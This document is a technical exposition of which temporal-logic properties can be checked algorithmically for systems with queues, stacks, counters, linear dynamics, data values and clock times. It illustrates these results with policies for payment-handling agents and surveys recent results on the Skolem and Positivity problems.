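To prove it, suppose there are infinite sequences in which no word is contained in a later one, and call them unordered. Build one by choosing the shortest word that can begin an unordered sequence, then the shortest that can follow it, and so on. No word in it is empty, since the empty word is contained in every other word. Infinitely many of the words begin with the same letter. Let wᵢ be the first of these. Keep the words before wᵢ, delete the first letter from wᵢ and from every later word that begins with the same letter, and drop the remaining words. The result is still unordered,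 because a containment in it would imply one in the original sequence. This is a contradiction, because its i-th word is shorter than wᵢ, which was the shortest possible choice.

The lemma gives no fixed limit on the number of steps, since a sequence can begin with n copies of a message, then n − 1 copies, and so on, for any n. *The Parametric Ordinal-Recursive Complexity of Post Embedding Problems* (2012) credits Chambart and Schnoebelen with a lower bound on the worst case in a class far beyond Ackermann, often called Hyper-Ackermann. Abdulla and Jonsson ran much less demanding experiments on sliding-window protocols, which number messages so that the receiver can detect losses and repetitions. The smallest protocol had 48 control states and took 0.01 seconds to check on a 1990s workstation, and the largest had 9,216 and took 64 seconds.

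The same reasoning applies to any well-structured transition system. In such a system, larger configurations can simulate smaller ones, and every infinite sequence of configurations contains one that is no larger than a later one. *On the Length of Strongly Monotone Descending Chains over ℕ^d* (2023) traces the backward search to early work on counters that a transition can reset to zero. Such a counter can model a budget that lapses at the end of each month.

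### Why infinite repetition is harder

Some liveness properties remain decidable for lossy queues. To check whether every trace eventually reaches a given set of control locations, Abdulla and Jonsson search forwards from the starting configuration. They end a branch when it reaches one of the locations or when its newest configuration contains an earlier one on the branch, and Higman's lemma guarantees that every branch ends. If the newest configuration contains an earlier one, the system can lose the extra messages and repeat the loop forever, so the property fails.

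The backward search no longer works for "infinitely often" properties. It would have to compute, for every n, the set of configurations from which the system can visit a location at least n times. These sets shrink as n grows, but Higman's lemma guarantees only that growing sequences of upward-closed sets eventually stop changing. For example, if each visit uses up one message and nobody sends more, the nth set contains the queues with at least n messages, so the sets never stop shrinking.

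The test that works for counters also fails for queues, because a frozen copy of a queue can lose messages. The final comparison could then succeed even though the real queue shrank during the loop.

No other algorithm can fill the gap. Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen, in *Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties*, list recurrent reachability, the question whether some trace visits a location infinitely often, among the undecidable problems for lossy queues, citing a second 1996 paper by Abdulla and Jonsson. One way to prove it is to take any Turing machine M and build a system that does the following:

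1. It puts any number of blank tape cells into a queue, followed by an end marker.
2. It simulates M on these cells. For each step of M, it passes through the queue, moving every message from the front to the end and changing the cells that M changes. If M needs more cells, the system waits forever.
3. If M halts, the system blanks all the cells, performs the action *restart*, and returns to stage 2.

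After stage 1 the number of messages never rises, so only finitely many can be lost. If the system restarts infinitely often, some simulation begins after the last loss and runs to the end without error, so M halts. Conversely, if M halts, the system can begin with enough cells, lose nothing and restart forever. The formula F G ¬restart therefore holds on every trace exactly when M never halts. The same construction does not show that safety is undecidable, because a single lost message can let the system reach *restart* even if M never halts.

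The reply rule is also undecidable. Mayr (1998) proves in *Lossy Counter Machines* that no algorithm can decide whether a machine whose counters may drop at any time can run forever from some starting values. Lossy queues can simulate such counters. A system with these queues can choose the starting values, receive one request, and then run the machine, with the option to reply and stop at any step. Some trace leaves the request unanswered exactly when the machine can run forever from some starting values.

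For lossy queues, an algorithm can therefore check every LTL safety property of the actions, but no algorithm can check full LTL. Restricting the control can restore decidability. Schnoebelen (2021), in *On Flat Lossy Channel Machines*, proves that recurrent reachability is NP-complete if the control graph has no nested cycles. Baier and colleagues instead give each message a fixed probability of vanishing at each step, and ask whether the system's remaining choices can be made so that it visits a set of locations infinitely often with positive probability. This is undecidable if the choices can depend on the whole history, but decidable if they can use only finite memory.

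The argument about restarts also applies to counters with resets. The system can imitate a zero test by guessing that the counter is zero and resetting it, and a wrong guess permanently lowers the total. For an agent with a budget that lapses each month, for example, safety properties of the actions are still decidable, but full LTL is not.

### Perfect queues, second stacks and other combinations

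A queue that never loses messages can store the tape of a Turing machine, so even reachability is undecidable for an agent that uses one. Abdulla and Jonsson mention two exceptions. If there is only one kind of message, the queue is just a counter, and if the queue has bounded length, the system is finite. A checker can also treat a perfect queue as lossy, which only adds traces, so a policy that passes the lossy check also satisfies the property with the perfect queue.

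Two stacks can store a tape, as in the proof for two-counter machines. Reachability is therefore undecidable for two agents that both delegate without a depth limit and coordinate through shared memory, even if that memory is finite. In 2005 Shaz Qadeer and Jakob Rehof proved that reachability becomes decidable if the system switches between the stacks at most k times. Between two switches only one stack changes, so the checker can apply the method for a single stack repeatedly. This also works for full LTL, because after the last switch the rest of the trace uses one stack. A policy that passes may still have a violation that needs more than k switches.

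An agent that delegates and also has a budget combines a stack with counters. In *PVASS Reachability is Decidable*, Guttenberg, Keskin and Meyer (2025) proved that reachability is decidable for this combination, a question that had remained open despite two decades of attempts. Their algorithm has Hyper-Ackermann complexity. LTL about actions is therefore decidable too. The checker looks for a recurring head, as for one stack, and uses a frozen copy of the counters to check that none of them falls.

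Reachability is still decidable if the system can test one counter for zero, but not if it can test two. *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026) proves that reachability is also decidable for a model whose runs can branch, dividing the counters between the branches, as an agent might split a budget between sub-agents. According to the same paper, it is not known whether reachability is decidable for unordered data nets, whose tokens carry data such as the identity of an invoice.

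In the table, specifications refer only to actions and control locations.

| Memory | Regular safety properties | Full LTL | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| one stack | decidable | decidable | a violating trace has a recurring head |
| counters without a zero test | decidable | decidable; undecidable if formulas can read the counters | higher counters never block a loop |
| one stack and counters without a zero test | decidable | decidable; undecidable if formulas can read the counters | a recurring head with no counter lowered |
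| counters with resets | decidable | undecidable | infinitely many restarts rule out endless errors |
| lossy queues | decidable | undecidable | infinitely many restarts rule out endless losses |
| two stacks, at most k switches | decidable | decidable | only one stack changes at a time |
| two stacks | undecidable | undecidable | the stacks hold a Turing machine's tape |
| perfect queue | undecidable | undecidable | the queue holds a Turing machine's tape |

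## Policies with linear dynamics, where the answer is unknown

For systems with stacks, counters or queues, researchers have mostly proved either that a checking algorithm exists or that none can. The question is still open for some much simpler systems. For example, a specification might limit the probability of being in a certain state at each step under a fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process. The probabilities change by the same linear rule at every step, with no stack, queue or test for zero, but whether an algorithm can always check such a limit has been an open question for decades.

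### A limit on one state

Suppose a company runs many identical office agents. Each agent is reading mail (state 1), preparing a payment (state 2) or connected to the bank (state 3). In any state it can wait or try to move on. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and takes the agent to the next state, or from state 3 back to state 1. If it fails, the agent stays where it is. The policy always tries to move on, and all agents start in state 1. The bank allows at most 36% of the agents to be connected at once.

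If the agents act independently and there are many of them, the share in each state is close to the probability that a single agent is there. Writing a, b and c for these probabilities, one step changes them to

a′ = 0.6a + 0.4c,  b′ = 0.4a + 0.6b,  c′ = 0.4b + 0.6c.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.432 | 0.288 |
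| 4 | 0.2832 | 0.3712 | 0.3456 |
| 5 | 0.3082 | 0.3360 | 0.3558 |
| 6 | 0.3272 | 0.3249 | 0.3479 |

The specification is G ¬over, where "over" is true at step n if cₙ > 0.36. This proposition describes the whole distribution, so the trace is the sequence of distributions. The finite-state check for Markov chains instead computes the probability that one agent's trace satisfies a formula. Here there is only one trace, but it can pass through infinitely many distributions without repeating any.

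In this example the rule holds. The share in state 3 has the form

cₙ = 1/3 + (2/3)·rⁿ·cos(nθ + φ),

where r is about 0.53 and θ and φ are fixed angles. It therefore differs from 1/3 by at most (2/3)·rⁿ. From step 6 onwards this is less than the gap between 1/3 and 0.36, and the table shows that steps 0 to 5 stay within the limit. With a limit of 0.35, the policy would violate the rule at step 5.

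The same method works for most limits in any finite Markov chain. In the long run the share approaches one value or cycles among finitely many, and an algorithm can compute these values. The rule fails if any of them is above the limit, and if all are below it, the algorithm needs to check only finitely many steps. The problem is harder when the limit exactly equals the highest long-run value. Whether the rule holds then depends on the sign of the difference between the share and that value, which shrinks towards zero but may keep changing sign. For the office agents that limit is 1/3, and the table shows a violation at step 4. In larger chains the difference can be much harder to analyse.

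### Linear recurrence sequences

The share in state 3 can also be computed without the other two:

cₙ₊₃ = 1.8cₙ₊₂ − 1.08cₙ₊₁ + 0.28cₙ.

For example, c₄ = 1.8 × 0.288 − 1.08 × 0.16 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.3456. A linear recurrence sequence is one in which every term is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms, and its order is the smallest possible d. A chain with m states gives sequences of order at most m. The room left below the limit, uₙ = 0.36 − cₙ, satisfies the same recurrence because the three coefficients sum to 1.

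There are two famous problems about such sequences:

- **Positivity:** are all terms non-negative? The rule "the share never exceeds 0.36" holds exactly if uₙ ≥ 0 for every n.
- **Skolem:** is some term zero? This corresponds to rules about exact hits, such as "the share is never exactly 0.36". A program loop that stops only when a variable equals zero raises the same question.

Every instance of these problems also comes from a Markov chain. The slides *On the Skolem problem* state both in terms of the top-right entry of Mⁿ, where M is a k × k matrix of whole numbers. Given M, one can build a chain with 2k states and the transition matrix

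P = J/(2k) + (ε/2)·N.

Here J consists entirely of ones, and N has four blocks, with M at the top left and bottom right and −M in the other two corners. The rows and columns of N add up to zero. The rows of P therefore add up to 1, and if ε is small enough, no entry is negative. The products JN and NJ are zero, so the two parts don't mix when P is multiplied by itself. For an agent that starts in state 1, the probability of being in state 2k after n ≥ 1 steps is

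1/(2k) − (εⁿ/2)·(top-right entry of Mⁿ).

This probability never exceeds 1/(2k) if and only if the entry is never negative, and it equals 1/(2k) exactly when the entry is zero. An algorithm that could decide, for any Markov chain, whether a probability ever exceeds a given limit would therefore solve Positivity, and one that could decide whether it ever equals a given value would solve Skolem.

An algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem. If v is a linear recurrence sequence of integers, then vₙ² − 1 is also a linear recurrence sequence, and its terms are all non-negative exactly when v has no zero term.

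As with reachability, computing one term after another eventually finds any violation. Nobody knows whether some algorithm can also recognise every sequence that has no violation. The mathematician Terence Tao called this gap "faintly outrageous" in the case of the Skolem problem (quoted in Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*).

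### How far the known algorithms reach

Every linear recurrence sequence is a sum of terms Q(n)·λⁿ, where each Q is a polynomial and the numbers λ, which may be complex, are the characteristic roots. The roots with the largest absolute value are dominant. A sequence is simple if no root is repeated, in which case every Q is a constant. Matrices that are diagonalisable, meaning that they have a full set of independent eigenvectors, give simple sequences. The survey by Bacik and colleagues puts the frontier here:

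| Sequences | Is some term zero? (Skolem) | Are all terms non-negative? (Positivity) | Are all terms non-negative from some point on? (Ultimate Positivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| order at most 4 | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| order 5 | open | decidable | decidable |
| order 6 or more, in general | open | open | open |
| simple, order 6 to 9 | open | decidable | decidable |
| simple, order 10 or more | open | open | decidable |

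The Skolem result for real numbers at order 4 dates from the 1980s, and Bacik (2025) extended it to complex algebraic numbers in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*. According to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026), the Skolem problem is still decidable at higher orders if there are at most three dominant roots and no ratio of two different roots is a root of unity.

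These results cover Markov chains with one more state than the orders alone would imply. In the difficult case, where the limit set on a state's share equals its long-run share, the root 1 cancels out and the order falls by one. An algorithm can therefore check such limits for every chain with at most six states, or ten if the matrix is diagonalisable.

An example from the survey shows how the proofs work. Let θ be the angle with cosine 4/5, and consider

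50·5ⁿ·(1 + cos nθ) − 24·3ⁿ.

The first part grows faster, but it becomes small whenever nθ comes close to an odd multiple of π. A theorem by Alan Baker implies that the distance between them is at least 1/n^C for a computable constant C. The first part therefore shrinks by at most a polynomial factor, while the ratio 5ⁿ/3ⁿ grows exponentially, so every term is positive from some computable step on. An algorithm can check the earlier terms directly.

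Baker's theorem no longer suffices when several rotations combine in an irregular way. The survey uses the sequence

wₙ = 2·(√65)ⁿ·(cos nα + 2 cos nβ),

where α and β are the angles of the complex numbers −4 + 7i and 8 + i. If both cosines had the same coefficient, their sum would factor into a product of two cosines, and Baker's theorem would apply to each. With coefficients 1 and 2, no known theorem gives a computable bound on how small the sum can become. Two specific problems are therefore unsolved:

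- **Does 2wₙ + n ever equal zero?** This sequence has order 6. Bacik and colleagues show that it has at most one zero, and that any zero must come after step 10¹⁰⁰⁰.
- **Is wₙ² − 2ⁿ always non-negative?** This simple sequence has order 10. It has no zeros, its terms are non-negative up to step 1,000,000, and they are positive from some point on. Nobody has a bound on where that point is.

Such cases are rare among randomly chosen recurrences. Nieuwveld and Ouaknine (2025) note in *On Expansions of Monadic Second-Order Logic with Dynamical Predicates* that almost all have either one dominant root or a simple form with two dominant roots. A checker may thus succeed on nearly every system it is given, even if the general problem stays open.

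### The obstacle at order 6

For sequences with repeated roots, a positivity algorithm at order 6 would solve another long-standing problem. Imagine a clock hand that turns by an angle θ at each step, where the sine and cosine of θ are nonzero rational numbers, such as 4/5 and 3/5. For a positive rational number r, let

tₙ = n(1 − cos nθ) − r sin nθ.

This sequence has order 6. Suppose that after n steps the hand is a small angle δ past its starting position. Since 1 − cos δ is about δ²/2 and sin δ is about δ, tₙ is about nδ²/2 − rδ, which is negative if δ is less than about 2r/n. The same sequence with +r in place of −r is negative when the hand is just short of its starting position.

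Checking the two sequences therefore shows whether the hand ever comes unusually close to its starting position for the number of steps taken. By varying r and removing early terms, we can measure how well fractions approximate θ/2π. Bacik and colleagues say that even estimating these constants is out of reach for any particular angle of this kind. An algorithm for Positivity at order 6 would compute them to any desired accuracy. So would an algorithm for Ultimate Positivity, which concerns closeness that recurs forever.

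Positivity may still be decidable, since the constants may well be computable by methods nobody has found. A proof of undecidability would have major consequences for approximation theory, because partial converses of the theorem hold. Simple sequences of order 10 present no comparable obstacle, but an algorithm for them would settle the open case of Skolem at order 5.

### What conjectures in number theory would settle

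Some sequences have an easy proof that they never reach zero. In the survey's sequence 26, 128, 134, …, with uₙ₊₃ = 11uₙ₊₂ − 49uₙ₊₁ + 75uₙ, every term leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so none is zero. The Exponential Local-Global Principle, a classical conjecture, implies that every simple sequence has such a proof for some divisor if it contains no zero when extended backwards as well as forwards. The backward condition is necessary because the Fibonacci numbers starting 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 contain no zero, but one step backwards leads to 0, and as a result they include infinitely many multiples of every positive whole number.

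If the principle is true, an algorithm can decide whether the extended sequence has a zero anywhere by searching for a zero and for a suitable divisor at the same time, because one of the searches must succeed. To decide whether a zero lies in the forward part, the known algorithm for simple sequences generally also relies on a weak form of a second conjecture, the p-adic Schanuel conjecture. The principle alone is enough for simple sequences of orders 5, 6 and 7. Any proof the search finds is valid whether or not the conjectures hold. They are needed only to show that the search always ends.

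A second approach covers all sequences, simple or not. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) study zeros that occur after more than exp(exp(10H log H)) steps, where H is the largest absolute value among the order, the coefficients and the starting values. If such a zero occurred at step n, an interval of length about n^(1/4) just below n would contain far fewer primes of a certain common kind than expected. A strengthened version of Harald Cramér's conjecture on gaps between primes rules this out. If this stronger conjecture is true, then for all but finitely many sequences, which have small H, an algorithm only has to check the terms up to the bound. The bound is far too large for practical use.

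Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle the matter, as Luca and colleagues note, because it would limit the gap after a prime p only to about √p·log p, which is longer than the interval in their argument. Cramér's conjecture would limit the gap to about (log p)². Luca and colleagues prove, without assuming any conjecture, that almost no whole number can be the position of such a late zero for any sequence.

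Both problems were still open in November 2026. *Higher Kloosterman sums in finite semi-simple algebras* (2026) gives order 4 as the limit for Skolem, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) also describes Skolem as unsolved. The first paper reports that discussions with GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, led to partial results. These show that some sequences in a special family have no zeros, but they don't give a general algorithm.

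### When "eventually" is easier than "always"

The same questions arise when a linear controller operates a machine whose behaviour is also linear. Policy and environment together form a linear dynamical system, in which a fixed matrix M takes each state x to Mx. Unlike the neural controllers for which reachability is undecidable, such a system cannot switch between rules or test whether a counter is zero. Each atomic proposition is true when the state lies in its target set, which is defined by polynomial inequalities. A simple example is "over", whose target set is everything on one side of a plane.

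Full LTL includes G ¬over, so an algorithm for full LTL would solve Positivity. But some formulas outside Safety LTL are easier to check than G ¬over. One is F G ¬over, which requires the share to stay within its limit from some point on. Checking it is the Ultimate Positivity problem, which an algorithm can decide for simple sequences of every order.

To see how, divide each term by the nth power of the dominant roots' absolute value. What remains is a constant plus several rotations, together with a part that shrinks exponentially. Unless a positive real number is among the dominant roots, the sequence is negative infinitely often. If there is one, an algorithm can compute the set of positions that the rotations approach, and then the lowest value on that set:

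- If the lowest value is positive, the sequence is positive from some point on.
- If it is negative, the sequence is negative infinitely often.
- If it is zero, a theorem on the growth of linear recurrences guarantees that the dominant part eventually outweighs the shrinking part, unless the dominant part is zero throughout. In that case the algorithm drops it and starts again with the remaining roots.

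The growth theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. An algorithm can therefore establish that violations eventually stop, but not when they stop, which is why the "always" version remains open. For lossy queues, by contrast, safety properties are the easier ones to check.

In 2021, Shaull Almagor and colleagues extended the decidable case, again for simple sequences, to all omega-regular properties that are prefix-independent, meaning that they don't depend on any finite beginning of the sequence. The recovery rule G(over → F ¬over) requires the share to return to its limit after every excess. It fails only if the share stays above the limit forever from some step on, so it is equivalent to G F ¬over, which is prefix-independent. An algorithm can therefore check that every excess ends, although nobody knows how to check in general that no excess occurs.

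For diagonalisable matrices, an algorithm for the Safety LTL formula G ¬over would also make full LTL decidable. Toghrul Karimov and colleagues proved in 2023 that a procedure for Positivity on simple sequences would decide every omega-regular property of such systems, with any target sets defined by polynomial inequalities. The procedure could find the point after which the dominant part outweighs the rest, which the growth theorem does not provide.

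### Systems for which full LTL is decidable

Other results need no unproved assumption. In 2022 Karimov and colleagues proved that, for systems with any number of variables, all omega-regular properties are decidable if each target set either lies in a three-dimensional subspace or is at most one-dimensional, like a curve. This covers every LTL formula about the three shares of the office agents, as long as polynomial inequalities define its propositions. In a larger chain, the result usually doesn't cover a limit on one state's share, because the set of distributions above the limit has too many dimensions.

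Beyond three dimensions, the problem can be as hard as Skolem. Bacik and Varonka (2026) show in *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* that reaching a four-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space is equivalent to Skolem at order 5. But if the system's states span six dimensions, reaching a four-dimensional subspace is decidable. The target then imposes two equations instead of one, so two recurrence sequences must be zero at the same step. Any such step is also a zero of every combination of the two, and the algorithm chooses a combination whose zeros it can find. In general, their method works if the target's dimension is at most 2 log₃ d, where d is the number of dimensions the states span.

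Vahanwala (2026) looks at the signs of a single sequence in *Model Checking for Noisy Toric Words*, replacing each term by +, − or 0. An algorithm can check this trace against any omega-regular property if the sequence meets one of four conditions:

- It has order at most 4.
- It has a single dominant root, which is real.
- It has two dominant roots whose ratio is not a root of unity.
- It has three dominant roots, none of them repeated, and the ratio of the two complex ones is not a root of unity.

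The case of two dominant roots includes sequences with repeated roots, which earlier results had excluded. Their signs are those of an expression such as sin(φ + nθ) + r(n), where r(n) tends to zero. Without r(n), the sign would depend only on the angle φ + nθ, which rotates by θ at each step. It would be positive when the angle is in one half of the circle and negative in the other. A trace that comes from rotations in this way is called a toric word. The term r(n) can change the sign when the angle is near a boundary between the halves, and this can happen infinitely often even though r(n) tends to zero.

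Vahanwala proves that the noise doesn't change which finite patterns occur infinitely often. The two boundaries are half a turn apart, and the hand turns by an irrational fraction of a circle, so it can never move exactly from one boundary to the other. Once the noise is small enough, a short stretch of the trace contains at most one sign that the noise could change. Moving the hand slightly would produce the same stretch without noise. Each pattern therefore either stops appearing or keeps returning after bounded gaps. If an algorithm can compute these bounds, a theorem by Alexei Semënov lets it decide every omega-regular property of the trace.

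The argument fails if the hand can move from one boundary to the other. Suppose the trace has a 1 when the hand is in a certain arc and a 0 otherwise, and the arc is exactly as long as one step and shorter than half the circle. Two 1s never occur in a row without noise, but with noise they can do so infinitely often, after longer and longer gaps. Vahanwala notes that, for noise of size at least 1/n, deciding whether this can happen would solve open problems about approximating numbers by fractions. So a property can be hard to check here even if it doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the trace.

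### Disturbances and rounding

Many of these difficulties disappear if the specification allows a margin. Bacik and colleagues report that an algorithm can decide the Pseudo-Skolem problem, which is whether, for every positive bound, disturbances within that bound at each step can bring the sequence to zero. If the answer is no, the undisturbed sequence never reaches zero either, so the exact-hit rule holds with some margin. If the answer is yes, the undisturbed sequence may still never reach zero. For diagonalisable systems, the corresponding problem for more general target sets is also decidable.

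If the limit in the Markov chain equals the long-run share, there is no such margin, because arbitrarily small disturbances can push the share above the limit. An engineer can avoid the open problem by requiring the long-run share to be at least 0.001 below the limit. A checker would reject any chain that fails this requirement and would need to examine only finitely many steps of the others.

Rounding can also help. If a computer rounds every value to a fixed number of significant digits, and the matrix has no negative entries, the digits eventually repeat and the exponents change at a steady rate. Bacik and colleagues note that all omega-regular properties are then decidable. A Markov chain's matrix has no negative entries, so an algorithm can check a rounded simulation of the office agents against full LTL. As with the water tank, the result applies only to the simulation. If the matrix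 has negative entries, rounding can make it undecidable whether the system reaches a given state, a question that can be decided in polynomial time without rounding.

### Random switching between linear rules

Some systems switch between several linear rules, for example when a motor fails. In a Markov jump linear system, a Markov chain determines which matrix applies next. Becker and Hermanns (2026) study these systems in *Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic*, using PCTL, the logic from the experiments with language models on grid worlds. If every "until" in a formula has a deadline, their algorithm can compute exactly which starting states satisfy the formula by working backwards from the deadline one step at a time.

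They also add formulas about the long-run average of the expected state, which an algorithm can check using the eigenvalues of one larger matrix. Their example specification requires that, with probability at least 0.3, the system reaches a state with an acceptable long-run average within five steps and stays in a safe region until then. Such formulas are useful because a system can be unstable from most starting states and still behave well from the ones that matter. Here too, a statement about the distant future is easier to check than one about every step before it.

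Becker and Hermanns describe the checking problem without a deadline as open. They argue that a system with a single matrix is an ordinary linear system, and deciding whether such a system reaches a target can be as hard as the Skolem problem. With several matrices, however, the problem is undecidable, by much the same reduction from Post's correspondence problem as for recurrent networks. The state stores the two joined strings as decimals, each matrix adds one pair of strings, and the target is the set of states where the two decimals are equal and nonzero.

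*Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) proves that, even for 2 × 2 integer matrices, no algorithm can decide whether some product of the given matrices is the zero matrix. The proof was developed with AI assistance and formalised in the proof checker Lean using OpenAI's Codex. Both undecidability proofs rely on applying different matrices in different orders. A fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process applies the same matrix at every step, so these proofs do not settle whether Positivity and Skolem are decidable.

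## Specifications that mention data values or clock times

The specifications so far use a fixed list of propositions, such as *pay* and *approve*. Many real rules also mention data values or clock times. For example, an agent must never pay a recipient whom the manager has blocked, must answer every client within a minute, and must not send anyone more than 100 dollars a day. With ten possible recipients, plain LTL can use one proposition for paying each of them. If anyone can be a recipient, no finite list of propositions is long enough. Plain LTL also cannot measure time, because it only counts steps.

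More expressive logics can make a specification hard to analyse even before there is a policy to check. Analysing a specification means determining whether any trace satisfies it (satisfiability), whether it forbids anything (nontriviality), or whether it implies another specification (refinement). Checking a policy means determining whether every trace of the closed loop satisfies the specification. For plain LTL, algorithms can answer all three questions about the specification. If the logic can refer to data values or clock times, even satisfiability can be undecidable, though in several of these logics the safety fragment remains decidable.

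### Storing a value and comparing it later

Suppose every step of a trace carries a value, such as the name of a recipient or client. The values come from an infinite set, and a formula can only test whether two of them are equal. LTL with a register adds the symbols ↓ and ↑. The formula ↓φ stores the current step's value in the register and then evaluates φ, and ↑ is true at any step whose value equals the stored one. Demri and Lazić, who study this logic in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, call ↓ the freeze quantifier.

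The rule about blocked recipients becomes

G(block → ↓ X G(pay → ¬↑)).

Whenever the manager blocks someone, the formula stores that person's name, and no payment may go to that name from the next step on. Similarly, G(request → ↓ F(reply ∧ ↑)) requires that every client who sends a request eventually gets a reply. As in Safety LTL, the safety fragment excludes formulas that contain U or F after negations are pushed down to the atoms. It therefore contains the rule about blocked recipients but not the one about replies.

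Lazić (2008), in *Safety Alternating Automata on Data Words*, proves that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for the safety fragment with one register. Refinement is also decidable, but no primitive recursive function bounds its running time. A program can compute these functions using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start. They include towers of exponentials n levels high, so even such a tower does not bound the worst-case running time.

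Satisfiability becomes undecidable if the logic allows formulas outside the safety fragment, past operators, or a second register. *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012) notes that a second register has this effect even on finite traces.

Losing the past operators is a real limitation. In plain LTL, (¬pay) W approve and G(pay → O approve) express the same approval rule. If every recipient needs a separate approval, the second version becomes

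G(pay → ↓ O(approve ∧ ↑)),

and Lazić notes that no formula with one register and only future operators can express a property of this kind.

First-order temporal logic, which Artale and colleagues study, can also mention data without giving up liveness. The rule about replies becomes ∀x G(request(x) → F reply(x)). Satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for several fragments of this logic, including the one with a single variable. But these fragments cannot express that each step names exactly one client, because they have no way to express that two clients are the same. In a trace for LTL with a register, every step carries exactly one value by definition.

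### Counting values instead of remembering them

One register is enough for any number of blocked recipients, because each *block* event starts a new obligation with its own stored name. After the manager blocks Ann, Ben and Cleo, three obligations are pending. An algorithm cannot list all possible names, but since formulas only compare names for equality, it can instead record how many names have each set of pending obligations. In this example, it would record three names that must not be paid.

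Lazić turns this record into a machine with counters that may increase by error at any time. These errors cannot make an unsatisfiable formula seem satisfiable, because each extra name only adds obligations. To check satisfiability, Lazić computes a number of steps, doubly exponential in the size of the formula, such that if the machine can run for that many steps, it can run forever.

To test whether a safety rule A implies a safety rule B, the algorithm looks for a trace that satisfies A and violates B. Because B is a safety property, its violation is complete after a finite prefix. The search proceeds as follows:

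1. It stores the starting configuration, which consists of a control state and the counter values.
2. It computes the successors of the stored configurations. It discards a successor if a stored configuration has the same control state and no higher counters, because the machine could reach the larger configuration from the stored one through errors.
3. When no successor is left to store, it looks for a stored configuration in which the violation of B is complete and from which the machine can run forever without violating A.

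Step 2 always ends, by Dickson's lemma. If B were not a safety property, a violation might take infinitely many steps, and the search could not find it.

Lazić remarks that the same method can check policies. The policy may be a register automaton, which has finitely many states and can store a fixed number of data values and compare new ones with them. An algorithm can decide whether all the automaton's traces satisfy a formula of the safety fragment with one register, but again no algorithm can do so in primitive recursive time.

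Checking such policies is undecidable for the full logic with one register. Some register automaton can produce every trace, so it satisfies ¬φ exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. The full logic allows negation everywhere, so an algorithm for checking policies would also decide satisfiability, which is undecidable for this logic.

### Deadlines in seconds

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, adds time limits to the temporal operators. A timed trace is a sequence of events with real-valued timestamps that never decrease and eventually pass every bound. F≤60 φ means that φ holds at some event within the next 60 seconds, and F=1 φ means that it holds at an event exactly one second from now. The reply rule with a deadline is

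G(request → F≤60 reply).

Safety MTL consists of the formulas in which, after negations are pushed inwards, every U and F has a finite time limit. G and R need no limit. Safety LTL has to exclude F, but Safety MTL can include F with a deadline because time eventually passes every bound. If a request must receive a reply within 60 seconds and none arrives, some event eventually occurs more than 60 seconds after the request, and the history up to that event is a bad prefix.

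Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, prove that satisfiability, refinement and the checking of policies are all decidable for Safety MTL. Here a policy is a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that it can reset and compare with whole numbers. One of their examples describes a process that needs exclusive use of a shared resource. Whenever the process requests the lock, it must acquire it within two seconds and release it exactly one second later:

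G(request → F<2(acquire ∧ F=1 release)).

In *On Metric Temporal Logic and Faulty Turing Machines*, Ouaknine and Worrell prove that full MTL is undecidable on infinite timed traces.

### Machines that gain symbols by mistake

Exact delays such as F=1 once seemed enough to make any such logic undecidable. Since timestamps are real numbers, one second can contain any number of events, so the events in one second can encode the whole tape of a Turing machine. A formula can require every event to be copied exactly one second later, except where the machine changes the tape, so that each second encodes the tape after one more step.

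In *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, Ouaknine and Worrell found a gap in this argument. The formula requires a copy of every event, but it cannot rule out additional events that are not copies. It therefore describes a machine whose tape may gain symbols by mistake. They prove that full MTL is decidable on finite timed traces, although not in primitive recursive time.

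The gap closes if formulas can refer to the past, because a formula can then require every event to be a copy of one that occurred one second earlier. It also closes if formulas are evaluated against the system's state at every instant instead of only at events. In that setting even Safety MTL is undecidable.

LTL with a register can describe faulty machines in much the same way, using equal values instead of equal delays to link a tape cell to its copy. A past operator can again require every copy to have an original. A second register can achieve the same effect, because the formula can store the values of two neighbouring cells and require their copies to be neighbours, so that no extra symbol can appear between them.

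Liveness formulas such as G F p control errors differently, by ruling out runs in which a loop goes on forever because errors refill a counter it is supposed to empty. The formula can do this by requiring the machine to leave the loop and return to some other location infinitely often. Ouaknine and Worrell's undecidability proof for full MTL needs a formula of this form. Similarly, an algorithm can decide whether a machine with lossy queues can reach a location once, but not whether it can reach that location infinitely often.

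### Why the search ends for Safety MTL

To check a policy, Ouaknine and Worrell build an automaton that accepts the bad prefixes of the formula. The automaton starts a separate clock for each pending obligation, so the number of clocks has no limit. If one client has waited 10.4 seconds and another 3.8, the algorithm stores only the whole seconds, 10 and 3, and the fact that the second client's clock will reach its next whole second first. Once a reading exceeds the largest constant in the formula, the algorithm stores only that fact.

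Each configuration then becomes a finite word over a finite alphabet. The algorithm searches forwards from the start and discards any configuration that contains one already stored. Higman's lemma, which also guarantees that the search for lossy queues terminates, implies that this search eventually finds a bad prefix or runs out of new configurations.

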